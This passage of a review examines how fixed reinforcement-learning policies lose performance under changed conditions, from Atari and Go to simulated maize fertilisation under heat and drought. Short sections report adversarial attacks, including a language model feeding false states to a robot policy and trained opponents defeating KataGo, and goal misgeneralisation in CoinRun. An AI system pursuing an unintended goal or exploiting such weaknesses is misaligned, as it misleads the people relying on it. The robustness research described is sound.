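- the rewards for a step, an obstacle and the goal went from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1 (reward mechanism).

The table shows the lowest success rate after each change, the final success rate and, in brackets, the score Wibowo and colleagues computed for the whole response. All figures are averages over five runs.

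| What changed | DQN (0.96 before) | A2C (0.81 before) | PPO (0.73 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting side | 0.29, then 0.48 (0.45) | 0.58, then 0.81 (0.72) | 0.33, then 0.62 (0.57) |
| View | 0.17, then 0.61 (0.53) | 0.33, then 0.65 (0.58) | 0.54, then 0.90 (0.73) |
| Rounding | 0.72, then 0.77 (0.76) | 0.76, then 0.78 (0.74) | 0.75, then 0.83 (0.78) |
| Moving obstacles | 0.66, then 0.91 (0.84) | 0.41, then 0.44 (0.45) | 0.29, then 0.40 (0.39) |
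| Rewards | 0.46, then 0.68 (0.66) | 0.53, then 0.61 (0.61) | 0.50, then 0.62 (0.54) |

The ranking of the algorithms depends on what changed. DQN scored best with moving obstacles and new rewards, A2C with the new starting side, and PPO with the shifted view and with rounding. Testing only moving obstacles would have made DQN look robust and PPO fragile, but the shifted view reverses that result. Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between methods are small compared with the variation across runs, so some of the gaps are too small to trust. The reversal between DQN and PPO is much larger than this variation.

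The bracketed figure is their shift adaptation score. Let A be the average success rate over the 50 episodes before the change, B the average over the 150 episodes after it, L the lowest rate after it and E the rate at the end. The first step combines A and B:

C = B + (A − B)(1 − B)/(2 − B).

The score is then

√(C·E) / (1 + (T/150)(1 − (E − L))(1 − E)),

where T is the number of episodes until the success rate climbs back to 0.90 after its lowest point. T is 150 if the rate never gets there, and 0 if the agent did not need to recover. For DQN with the shifted view, C was 0.64, E was 0.61, L was 0.17 and T was 128, which gives 0.63/1.18, or 0.53.

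The separate figures are more informative than the score C, because C partly rewards past success. An agent that falls from 0.96 to an average of 0.44 gets a C of about 0.63, while an agent that had been at 0.44 all along gets 0.44. The formula's recovery target of 0.90 is also higher than A2C and PPO had reached before the change, so once they had dropped, they could "recover" only by performing better than they ever had.

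The success rates do not show whether performance fell gradually or abruptly, because each is a moving average over 50 episodes. One failed episode can lower the average by at most 0.02, so even a policy that failed every episode after the change would produce a gradual decline. The first episode after the change is still informative, because the agent has not yet learned from the new conditions. When DQN started from the new side, its average fell by the full 0.02 in that episode, which is possible only if it failed in all five runs. With rounding, the average did not change. Five episodes are too few to measure a loss, but they suggest that changing the starting side reduced performance immediately.

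How much of the loss a better policy could avoid may depend on what changed. The shifted view contains every cell that the old one did, in a different place, so a policy trained on it should do as well as before, and PPO did recover the loss within 150 episodes. Moving obstacles, however, may make the task harder for any policy. Under the new rewards, the best policy may even reach the goal less often. The reward for reaching the goal used to offset the penalty for 100,000 steps and now offsets the penalty for only ten. If standing still carries no penalty, an agent that starts more than ten steps from the goal now gets a higher return by staying where it is.

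### Larger and larger changes to fixed policies

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger set of tests, with more than 60 tasks, most of them in simulated robotics. Experimenters can disturb what the agent observes, the rewards it receives, its actions or the environment. A disturbance can be random noise, a change chosen by an adversary, a change in the robot's own body (such as a longer torso) or a change in its surroundings (such as wind). It can occur at every step, at intervals or once per episode.

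In one experiment, they trained PPO without noise on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, then tested the fixed policy at two levels of noise. Without noise, it earned a return of 5,751. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in its observations cut the return to 901, a loss of 84 per cent, and noise of 0.15 cut it to 616. The same two levels of noise in its actions reduced the return by 34 and 47 per cent. The comparison between observations and actions is loose, because the same standard deviation may not disturb both equally. If the square law held in this range, raising the noise by half would multiply the loss by 2.25, but the loss grew by a factor of only 1.06 for observations and 1.37 for actions. Any range where the loss is mild and accelerating must therefore lie below 0.10, which they did not test.

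Noise would reduce any policy's return to some extent, but retraining can probably recover part of this loss, because Gu and colleagues found steeper losses when training had not included the noise. They also tested noise in the rewards, but that test concerns only training, since a fixed policy does not use the rewards it receives.

RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes, comes closest to testing the effect of weather. It includes the driving simulator CARLA, where policies trained on highways drove without further training under three levels of changed weather and lighting, and then on unfamiliar roads with roundabouts and tunnels. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed the results, but the losses are approximate because they read the starting returns off published graphs.

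| Training method | Return in training | Loss, easy weather | Loss, medium | Loss, hard | Loss on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 92 | 3% | 32% | 51% | 86% |
| SVEA | 90 | −8% | 28% | 76% | 96% |
| DrQ-v2 | 90 | 58% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| DrQ | 38 | 17% | 43% | 40% | 58% |

SRM and SVEA fit the Iowa pattern, losing little or no return in the easy weather and at least half in the hard weather. DrQ-v2 had the same return in training as SVEA but lost more than half of it in the easy weather. As with the controllers for Doyle's problem, performance in the training conditions was a poor predictor of how well a policy tolerated change. SVEA, despite tolerating the easy weather, lost nearly all of its return on unfamiliar roads.

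The table cannot show whether a loss is gradual or abrupt, because easy, medium and hard are labels the benchmark's designers chose, not equal steps along a scale. A jump in the loss between two columns may come from uneven spacing between the levels. Some of the hard weather may also make driving worse for every policy.

A test of teamwork showed a clearer threshold. Fujimoto and colleagues trained five agents to run a simulated power system together, then replaced some of them with equally well-trained agents from a different team. Replacing one or two had a slight effect, but replacing three lowered the group's performance sharply. This threshold applied only to competent replacements, since a single untrained agent did more harm than three trained outsiders. Teammates are part of the environment for the remaining agents, so counting how many parts of the environment had changed would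 have wrongly predicted more harm from the three trained outsiders.

The timing of a disturbance can also change how algorithms rank. In Atari games, the same researchers altered the image slightly, in the way that would most mislead the network. When the alteration was constant, PPO generally lost as much as A2C or more. When it came and went at random, PPO had higher forecasts than A2C in most games, apparently because it went back to choosing good actions whenever the alteration stopped. However, the prediction intervals overlapped in every game except Pong. An operator who expects brief sensor faults might therefore prefer a different policy than an operator who expects a permanent fault.

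None of these changes closely resembles a drought. Random noise pushes a robot one way and then the other, whereas a drought keeps drying the soil for weeks. One setting in *Robust Gymnasium* raises gravity by half, an extreme change that no robot on Earth will face. The episodes are also short, which leaves little time for the slow drift into unfamiliar states that could ruin an irrigation policy late in a season.

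### Policies that memorise their training levels

Much of the early work on this subject used games, where researchers noticed that agents trained and tested on the same levels might be memorising them. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, 16 games in which a program generates endless new levels. They trained PPO agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on levels drawn from the full range.

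In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, beyond a certain number of levels, adding more also improved performance on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied training set works as a kind of curriculum, where learning some levels helps the agent with others. Larger networks also generalised better.

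In another experiment, agents played levels in a fixed order and had to complete each one before moving on to the next. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers presented levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, so in one sense the environment had not changed. The agents failed because they had seen too few examples of it. The Iowa policy, trained on a single year of weather, is like an agent trained on a single level, although maize seasons differ less from each other than levels do. If such a policy fails in a hot year, training it on a wider sample of ordinary years may help more than retraining it for a new climate.

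### Easier games and lower scores

A drop in score after a change might only mean that the game has become harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making Atari games easier, or changing only their appearance. Their software, HackAtari, edits a game's memory while the game runs. They tested six kinds of agent, including DQN and PPO, on 17 games and about 30 variations, with no training on the variations.

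They also recruited about 130 people online, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and one variation. Across 15 games, human scores were higher on the variation in 13, slightly lower in one and clearly lower in another, a version of Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. These scores can partly substitute for those of a retrained policy. If beginners do better after the change, good play must still be possible, so a policy whose score collapses has lost performance that could be recovered.

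Many policies collapsed. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road full of moving cars, stopping all the cars cut PPO's score from 31 to 8 and DQN's from 27 to 0. In Pong, PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15 when the opponent stood still while the ball travelled towards the agent. Earlier work identified the cause in Pong. The opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's position. Maps of the image regions that influenced the agent's decisions highlighted the ball and both paddles, so most people would have thought the agent was watching the ball. The correct action for each position of the ball had not changed, but the policy failed because it relied on the opponent's position, which was a reliable cue only in training.

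In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of blocks. Experiments on this game give the clearest evidence that the size of a change does not predict how much performance falls. Colouring all the blocks red altered a large part of the picture, but PPO's score went from 391 to 413, a difference within the measurement uncertainty. Colouring only the small paddle and ball red reduced the score from 391 to 4.

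Space Invaders comes closer to a graded test, since the researchers moved the player's protective shields to the right by one pixel and then by three:

| Agent | Original | Moved 1 pixel | Moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

DQN lost about two thirds of its score when the image shifted by one pixel, a change people often do not notice. PPO's scores barely changed, given the uncertainty, and those of IMPALA, which trains on many copies of the game in parallel, may have declined gradually. How performance declines therefore depends on the combination of policy and change. IMPALA was the most tolerant of the six overall, but even its scores fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that people played.

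Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image lost almost no performance when colours changed. Changes in how the game worked still reduced their performance sharply, so difficulty interpreting images explains only part of the problem.

### One cell and one strange opponent

Dyna-Q is an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and practises in it. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that moving one obstacle in a maze often leaves Dyna-Q with a poor route until it has updated the model.

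Opening a cell can create a recoverable loss without lowering the policy's return. In an invented example, each step gives a reward of −1 and a wall forces the agent to take a 40-step route. Removing one block opens a 10-step route. A fixed policy still takes 40 steps, so its return stays at −40 and does not reveal the change. The best possible return has risen from −40 to −10, so the unavoidable loss is −30, the recoverable loss is 30 and the total loss is zero. Other changes to a single cell out of hundreds have different effects. Removing a block in a corner that no good route passes through would change nothing, but if a new block falls on the agent's route, a policy that always moves in the same direction from each cell may push against it forever.

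An adversary can search for the most harmful change of this kind. In one test in *Robust Gymnasium*, a language model received the current state and reward of a simulated four-legged robot and chose a false state to show the robot's policy. The language model's disturbances lowered PPO's return more than random ones from the same range.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The training took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponents won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Their main strategy was to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the whole group. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72 per cent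 of the time.

Only the opponent has changed in these games, and it is weak enough to lose to amateurs. Because much weaker players than KataGo can beat it, nearly all of KataGo's lost performance is recoverable in principle, but recovering it has proved difficult. KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an adversary, after further training of its own, then won 65 per cent of games against a version of KataGo from December 2023. Another adversary won 56 per cent against a version from May 2024 that examined 65,536 positions per move. Retraining had made the attacks less successful but had not removed the weakness.

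Because weather does not search for a controller's weak points, these results are little help in estimating how often a farm or a building would meet such conditions. They do show that conditions very similar to familiar ones can be harmful, and that millions of successful games may never reveal them. Weather that people find unusual is also not always hard for a policy, which may cope easily with a heatwave and then fail in weather that nobody would remark on.

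### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

Most of the policies described so far lost competence, missing the ball or letting their stones be captured. A policy can also remain skilful after a change but pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies expertly on its way to the end, often passing the coin.

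The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. Adding more levels would have helped the agent distinguish the two goals only if some of those levels placed the coin elsewhere.

The kind of failure is often hard to identify from a score. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey and earns points along the way by collecting fruit and punching monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, PPO's typical score fell from 13,525 to 0, even though the way to the joey was now safe. They take this as a sign that the agents had learned to value fighting above the rescue. However, the original game does reward fighting, and an agent that was simply lost without its usual cues could also score 0. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require watching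 what the agent does.

The same problem could occur on a farm if a watering controller learns to keep the surface moist in a simulator where a moist surface always means moist roots. On soil that dries out from below, it might do this perfectly while the crop wilts. An alarm for erratic watering would not go off, so the farmer would have to measure moisture at the roots or wait for the harvest to find the problem.

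## Simulated maize farms under heat and drought

The claim that fixed policies tolerate small changes but fail in extreme weather comes from simulated maize fields, where the damage from a dry spell builds up over weeks. Researchers at the University of Iowa have published three such studies. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained a fertiliser policy on the Iowa weather of 1999, made that weather hotter or drier in steps, and compared the unchanged policy with new ones trained on each altered season. They first circulated the study in 2024 and kept its conclusion when they published it in *Scientific Reports* in June 2026. They mostly discuss harvests and nitrogen, but the returns, which can be calculated from their tables, support the conclusion only in part.

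### What the policy controls and how it learns

All three studies use Gym-DSSAT, which connects a learning program to DSSAT, a crop simulator that agronomists have used for more than 30 years. On each simulated day, the program receives a set of readings and chooses how much nitrogen to apply. DSSAT then calculates how much the maize grows and how much nitrate washes out of the soil. In the first study, the policy can apply up to 200 kg per hectare a day in steps of 10. Wang and colleagues left irrigation out of that study because farmers in Iowa usually rely on rain. During a drought, the policy can therefore change only when and how much it fertilises, which limits how much performance retraining could recover.

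The policy uses a deep Q-network, the algorithm called DQN in the grid and Atari experiments. It picks the amount of nitrogen with the highest predicted return, or Q value. Training corrects the predictions with the rule

Q_new(o, a) = Q(o, a) + α[R + γ max Q_T(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)],

where o is the last five days of readings, a is the amount applied, R is the day's reward, o′ is the five-day window one day later, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the network predicts a return of 500 from applying 20 kg. The nitrogen costs 7.80, and the next day the network's highest prediction is 530. The better estimate is then −7.80 + 0.99 × 530, or about 517, so training moves the prediction up slightly from 500. Q_T is a second copy of the network that follows the first one slowly, which keeps the targets steady while the predictions change.

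Wang and colleagues gave the network a gated recurrent unit, a layer that processes the five days in order and carries a summary of 64 numbers from each day to the next. Learned gates control how much of the old summary the layer keeps at each step. A more complex design, long short-term memory, gave similar results but took longer to train.

Over a season, the rewards add up to

return = 0.07087·Y − 0.39·N − 1.95·L,

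where Y is the yield, N the nitrogen applied and L the nitrate leached, all in kilograms per hectare. The first two weights are 1999 prices, and the third is five times the price of nitrogen. A kilogram of nitrogen therefore pays for itself if it adds at least 5.5 kg of maize. Leaching hardly affects the return, because its penalty stays below 0.6 in every condition. Some leaching figures differ between the revised tables and those that Wang and colleagues first released in January 2024, but the yields and nitrogen amounts are the same.

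### Returns in hotter and drier versions of 1999

Wang and colleagues simulated warming by adding 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 °C to every day of 1999, and drought by cutting each day's rain by between 20 and 80 per cent. They changed temperature and rain separately. In each condition they ran three policies: the fixed 1999 policy, a policy re-learned in that condition, and Gym-DSSAT's expert schedule, which applies 224 kg of nitrogen whatever the weather.

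The returns below are calculated from the yields, nitrogen and leaching in the study's revised tables, at 1999 prices. For the unaltered 1999 season, they match the study's own returns to within one unit. The recoverable loss is measured against the re-learned policy, and both losses are calculated from unrounded returns.

| Condition | Fixed policy | Re-learned policy | Expert schedule | Total loss | Recoverable loss |
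|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 weather | 585 | 585 | 567 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 °C | 623 | 655 | 642 | −38 | 32 |
| +1 °C | 672 | 676 | 651 | −87 | 5 |
| +2 °C | 608 | 616 | 574 | −23 | 8 |
| +5 °C | 250 | 322 | 260 | 335 | 72 |
| 20% less rain | 543 | 570 | 558 | 42 | 27 |
| 35% less rain | 510 | 533 | 537 | 74 | 23 |
| 50% less rain | 438 | 470 | 452 | 147 | 33 |
| 65% less rain | 267 | 354 | 309 | 318 | 87 |
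| 80% less rain | 100 | 270 | 198 | 484 | 170 |

The rainfall results come closest to the claimed pattern. The recoverable loss stays between 23 and 33 until half the rain is gone, then rises to 87 and then 170. In the driest case, the fixed policy earns little more than a third of what the re-learned one does. Even so, retraining recovers only 35 per cent of the total loss in that case, and 22 per cent at +5 °C. If the re-learned policies are close to the best possible ones, the rest of the loss is unavoidable.

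In a mild drought with 20 per cent less rain, by contrast, the fixed policy loses only 42, and the re-learned policy recovers 27 of that, or about two thirds. If the recoverable loss grew with the square of the rainfall cut, as it does near the optimum of a smooth system, a recoverable loss of 170 at 80 per cent would imply only about 11 at 20 per cent, rather than 27. The fixed policy tolerates the mild drought in that little income is at stake, but a better policy could have avoided most of the loss.

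Warming of up to 2 °C is a poor test of the policy's tolerance because it improves the weather for maize. The fixed policy earns 87 more at +1 °C than it did in 1999, and 23 more at +2 °C. A farmer who looked only at income would see no problem in any of these seasons. However, the fixed policy earns 5 per cent less than the re-learned one at +0.5 °C and 1 per cent less at +2 °C. The loss that re-learning could recover is therefore about four times as large under the smallest warming as under a warming of 2 °C.

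This reversal may be an accident of a single season. At +0.5 °C, the fixed policy harvests about 500 kg less than the re-learned one and uses only 10 kg less nitrogen, but at +1 °C their harvests are almost identical. Wang and colleagues report one result for each condition and no spread over repeated training runs, so their tables don't show how much such a gap would vary. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of 170, but it might explain gaps of 5 or 30.

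### Why the fixed policy loses money

The fixed policy wastes fertiliser in the heat. It rightly applies less nitrogen at +2 °C, but at +5 °C it applies 250 kg, while the re-learned policy applies 60 kg. The two harvests differ by only 28 kg, so the re-learned policy earns more entirely because it uses 190 kg less nitrogen. A farmer could not have predicted this increase from the fixed policy's behaviour up to +2 °C.

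Under drought, by contrast, the fixed policy loses much of its harvest. With 80 per cent less rain, it applies 180 kg of nitrogen and harvests 2,406 kg of maize, while the re-learned policy applies 100 kg and harvests 4,360 kg. The larger harvest accounts for 138 units of the 170-unit gap between the two policies. The expert schedule applies more nitrogen than either policy and still harvests 4,025 kg, so the amount of nitrogen can't explain the difference in harvest, and the timing must matter. The fixed policy may do badly because it avoids fertilising on rainy days to limit leaching. In a very dry year, nitrogen that lands on dry soil may stay near the surface, out of reach of most roots.

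### An expert schedule as a rival

Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that the fixed policy achieves good yields and low costs under minor climate fluctuations, but they do not mention there how it compares with the expert schedule. The schedule beats the fixed policy at every rainfall cut, including the mildest, as well as at +0.5 °C and, narrowly, at +5 °C. The fixed policy is ahead only in the original weather and at +1 and +2 °C, by 17 to 34 units.

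With 35 per cent less rain, the schedule slightly outperforms the re-learned policy, at about 537 against 533. The re-learned policy was trained on this same season, so it evidently did not reach the best available return. The true recoverable loss must be at least 26, the gap between the schedule and the fixed policy.

The discount factor may be part of the reason. The learned policies are trained to maximise a discounted return, but the returns in the table, like those in the study, are undiscounted. In this condition, the schedule spends about 25 more on nitrogen than the re-learned policy and harvests maize worth 28 more, a small profit. If the harvest comes about 100 days after the nitrogen, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the 28 to about 10, so the extra nitrogen lowers the discounted return. More training would not correct this, so the developers would have to raise the discount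 factor or change the reward.

A farm with 80 per cent less rain could raise its return from 100 to 198 without retraining, by switching to the schedule. This increase is more than half of what the re-learned policy gains. Using the schedule every year would lower the return by 17 in weather like that of 1999 and raise it by 14 to 98 in the drier versions of that weather.

### The heatwave of 1983 and the drought of 1988

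Wang and colleagues also used the recorded weather of 1983 and 1988, because adding the same number of degrees to every day does not produce a real heatwave. In 1983, June was 3.1 °C hotter and August 4.3 °C hotter than the year before, but the season as a whole was wetter. In 1988, August was 6.3 °C hotter than in 1987 and had far less rain, although July and September had more. For each of the two years, they trained a policy on the previous year, ran it unchanged through the 1983 or 1988 season, and compared it with a policy trained on that season.

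The incomes in the table are again calculations at 1999 prices. They omit leaching, which the study does not give for these years.

| Season | Policy trained on | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1982 | 10,923 | 270 | 669 |
| 1983, heatwave | 1982 | 7,318 | 320 | 394 |
| 1983, heatwave | 1983 | 8,098 | 110 | 531 |
| 1987 | 1987 | 9,963 | 180 | 636 |
| 1988, drought | 1987 | 3,820 | 200 | 193 |
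| 1988, drought | 1988 | 4,344 | 130 | 257 |

Retraining recovers 22 per cent of the yield lost in the 1983 heatwave and 9 per cent of that lost in the 1988 drought. It recovers a larger share of the lost income, about 50 per cent and 15 per cent, because the retrained policies also use less nitrogen. In the heatwave, the old policy applied almost three times as much nitrogen as the new one and produced a smaller harvest. Although the drought caused the greater loss of income, retraining recovers more money in the heatwave.

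Yields in the 1988 drought were between those under the 65 and 80 per cent rainfall cuts, where retraining recovered 27 and 35 per cent of the lost income respectively. Retraining recovered only 15 per cent in this real drought, which suggests that the uniform cuts exaggerate its value, although one drought isn't enough evidence to be sure.

The simulated harvest fell by 33 per cent in 1983, close to the 32 per cent fall that Wang and colleagues cite for Iowa as a whole. They take the simulated fall as a sign that the 1982 policy did not suit the heatwave. But Iowa's farmers were not following that policy, so the match is evidence about the simulator and provides little evidence of how well the policy managed fertiliser.

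In 1988, the simulated harvest fell by about 62 per cent, while Iowa's actual harvest fell by 38.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger simulated drop to their omission of irrigation, but they omitted it because Iowa maize is usually rain-fed, which makes this explanation less convincing. The difference may come more from the simulation's use of one location with one soil. The state figure averages over many farms, some of which probably had more rain or soil that held more water.

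### Training on the season being tested

Wang and colleagues tested each re-learned policy on the same season they had trained it on. The 1988 policy, for example, was trained on the daily weather of 1988 before it fertilised that year's crop. No farmer could have trained it in time, because the weather records were complete only when the season was over. A farmer could have used it in 1989, but it would have helped only if that year's weather resembled the weather of 1988.

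This advantage is larger because the weather was the same in every training season and one of the policy's ten readings is the number of days since planting. The network could therefore learn that heavy rain falls on, say, day 73 and time the nitrogen around it, without learning how to respond to rain in general. That would be a shortcut like the one the Pong agents took when they relied on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The 1999 policy's behaviour is consistent with such a shortcut, since it applied exactly 180 kg at every level of rainfall even though its readings included daily rain and soil moisture.

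In the altered versions of 1999, rain still fell on the same days, so what the fixed policy had learned about the timing of rain remained partly useful. The 1982 policy did not have that advantage in 1983, so its drop in performance combines the effect of the heatwave with the effect of an unfamiliar year. Separating the two would require running the 1982 policy through several ordinary years. If its performance fell as much in those years, the heatwave would not be the main cause, and the policy would resemble the Procgen agents that had trained on too few levels.

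The expert schedule does not use information about the coming weather, so it gives a rough idea of how much of the loss can be recovered without hindsight. In the severest drought, with 80 per cent less rain, it makes up 98 of the 170 units between the fixed and the re-learned policy, more than half the gap. At +5 °C it makes up only 10 of 72. Nearly all of the gap in the heat came from cutting nitrogen to 60 kg, and without advance information about the weather, a policy might not have been able to predict the poor harvest early enough to do this. It might still have learned to cut back after a hot spring, so the 10 units are a lower limit.

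Every simulation, including those of 1983 and 1988, used soil data from 1999, so the results do not show how the policies would perform on another soil. This may be a serious gap, because the learned policy in *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency*, a separate study of reinforcement learning for fertiliser, came close to the optimum but had difficulty with soils of a different texture.

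The simulator is also less reliable in extreme weather. In their revised version, Wang and colleagues warn that DSSAT may underestimate leaching in very dry soil, because its designers calibrated it on a plausible range of past conditions. This error matters little, since leaching barely affects the return. But DSSAT also simulates the yields at 80 per cent less rain, under the same unusual conditions, and an error in those would affect the return directly. Wang and colleagues did not raise rainfall above its 1999 level, because DSSAT can't predict flood damage.

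### Learning one climate after another

Retraining a policy on drought may also make it perform worse in ordinary years. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Agricultural Management under Climate Changes*, Wang, Jha and Xiao (2024) report that a policy trained on normal conditions performed much worse in normal weather after they fine-tuned it on extreme conditions. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. They looked for a way to train a policy on several climates in sequence while keeping what it had learned from each.

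Their preferred method is elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. After training on task A, the network has parameters θ_A. While it trains on task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the ordinary training loss on B, λ sets how strongly to protect A, and Fᵢ measures how sensitive the network's output on A is to parameter i. Take λ = 1 and two parameters with sensitivities of 10 and 0.1. Moving each by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss for the first and 0.0125 for the second. Training on the new task therefore mostly changes parameters that the old task hardly used.

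The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Given the data from both tasks, the most probable parameters are those that fit the data from B well and were already probable given A. The exact distribution of parameters after A is too complicated to compute, so the method replaces it with a bell curve centred on θ_A, narrow for sensitive parameters and wide for the rest. The negative logarithm of this curve is the squared penalty, apart from a constant. The sensitivities Fᵢ are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix. Using only these entries reduces computation but misses cases where two parameters matter only in combination.

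Wang, Jha and Xiao first tested the method on 1982 and 1983. In this new experiment, the policy trained only on 1982 earned 66 per cent as much in 1983 as the policy trained on 1983 did. The same ratio was about 74 per cent when calculated from incomes in the first study. The difference may give a rough idea of how much such results vary between training runs. The policy trained on 1983, the heatwave year, also did worse in 1982 than the one trained on 1982, so the problem isn't confined to policies that move from ordinary to extreme weather.

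A network trained on 1982 and then 1983 with elastic weight consolidation performed better over the two years combined than either single-year policy. The researchers compared it with rehearsal, which mixes stored experience into new training. They stored the last 75,000 daily records from training on 1982 and drew half of each new training batch from these records and half from 1983. Rehearsal did slightly better in 1983 but forgot more of 1982. They attribute the greater forgetting to the limited memory and note that rehearsal often matches or outperforms elastic weight consolidation when it has more storage. Elastic weight consolidation gave returns 4 to 5 per cent lower with PPO than with the deep Q-network.

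They then trained one policy on the 1999 weather followed by five levels of warming, from +1 to +5 °C, and another on the 1999 weather followed by the five rainfall cuts. At the smallest temperature increases, the fixed 1999 policy did about 3 per cent better than the warming policy. The warming policy took the lead at +2 °C and was 26.5 per cent ahead at +5 °C. With 80 per cent less rain, the rainfall policy earned 92.6 per cent of the benchmark (the return of a policy trained for that condition alone), while the fixed policy earned 37 per cent. On the scale of the earlier table, these are returns of about 250 and 100, against a benchmark of 270.

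A single policy can therefore come close to a specialist's performance in a severe drought. However, this policy had trained on exactly the same drought, with the rain of 1999 reduced by 80 per cent on the same days. It had also trained for 21,000 simulated seasons, 6,000 on the first condition and 3,000 on each later one, compared with 6,000 for the fixed policy.

### When the days are no longer the same

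Wang, Jha and Xiao used a weather generator called WGEN to create 100 random seasons for each condition, to remove the advantage of knowing the calendar. The monthly averages matched the intended warming or drought, but the daily weather varied. Each policy was tested on the same 100 seasons. At +5 °C, the sequentially trained policy earned 8.8 per cent more than the fixed one on average, producing 2.5 per cent more maize with 21 per cent less nitrogen. With 80 per cent less rain, it earned 47.3 per cent more than the fixed policy.

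On the 1999 calendar, its advantage had been 26.5 per cent at +5 °C and about 150 per cent in the most severe drought (92.6 against 37). Random weather reduced the advantage to roughly a third of its former size in both cases. Familiarity with that season therefore probably explains much of the original gap, although other differences between the two tests may have contributed. The remaining advantage, which is still large in a severe drought, is better evidence because neither policy had seen the seasons before.

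In the random seasons without warming, the fixed policy had slightly higher returns and yields, while the sequentially trained policy, which had been prepared for heat, used about 20 per cent less nitrogen. At +3 °C and above, the sequentially trained policy did better on all the reported measures.

These results support training a policy for drought before one occurs. They provide less evidence about retraining after a drought, because the sequentially trained policies had finished learning before the test began and, like the policy they beat, did not change during it. Wang, Jha and Xiao also did not try training one policy on all six conditions mixed together, which would avoid most forgetting without any penalty. A developer with a simulator can generate every condition from the start and has little need to train on them in sequence. Sequential training matters more when a farm's policy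 can be trained on each new climate only as it arrives.

### Training on generated weather

In the third study, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation Considering N2O Emissions* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the simulated farm is at a research station in Michigan and can be irrigated. Each day the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of nitrogen and water, with up to 80 kg of nitrogen per hectare and 40 mm of water. Water use and estimated emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that fertilised soil releases, also reduce the reward. The climate simulations first appeared in a preprint, *Intelligent Agricultural Management Considering N2O Emission and Climate Variability with Uncertainties* (2024).

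The researchers trained the fixed policy on the actual weather of 2012. For each level of warming or drought, they fine-tuned a copy of it on random seasons from WGEN and then compared the two policies over 300 generated seasons. The random seasons kept the fine-tuned policy from memorising a single season's weather, the most serious form of hindsight, but it was still trained in advance for the kind of climate it would face.

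With 80 per cent less rain, the retrained policy harvested 120 per cent more maize on average than the fixed one. The retrained policy quadrupled its irrigation to keep its yield steady, while the fixed policy applied about the same amount of water and nitrogen at every level of rainfall. In the first study, which had no irrigation, the corresponding gain from retraining was 81 per cent. When a policy can replace missing rain with irrigation, retraining can recover much of the loss that would be unavoidable on a rain-fed farm. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because their sites, years and rewards differ.

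In the warming experiments, the fixed policy, trained only on 2012, used on average 149 per cent more nitrogen and 341 per cent more water than the retrained policies across temperature increases of up to 3 °C, and harvested slightly less. The retrained policies consistently earned more, including under random weather with no warming, so the fixed policy was wasteful even when the climate had not changed. Wang and colleagues explain that it had adjusted to one average climate, but they also describe 2012 as unusual, with about 25 per cent less rain in August and September than in preceding years and higher temperatures. A policy trained on such a summer might well learn to irrigate heavily every year.

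Those figures also suggest that more irrigation was not the whole remedy for the drought. If the fixed policy used as much water in the drought runs as in the warming runs, it was already applying over four times the retrained policy's usual amount, so the retrained policy's fourfold increase would have brought it to roughly the same total. Much of the difference in yield would then have to come from timing, as with nitrogen in the Iowa drought.

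In the warming experiments, retraining substantially reduced nitrate leaching but raised estimated nitrous oxide emissions by about 0.1 kg per hectare, even though the retrained policies used less nitrogen. Wang and colleagues had not expected this increase. They suggest that the savings on water, nitrogen and leaching raised the reward by more than the extra emissions lowered it. The emissions estimate is uncertain because the measurements behind it came from fields that had all received 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare, so the researchers had to extrapolate to other amounts.

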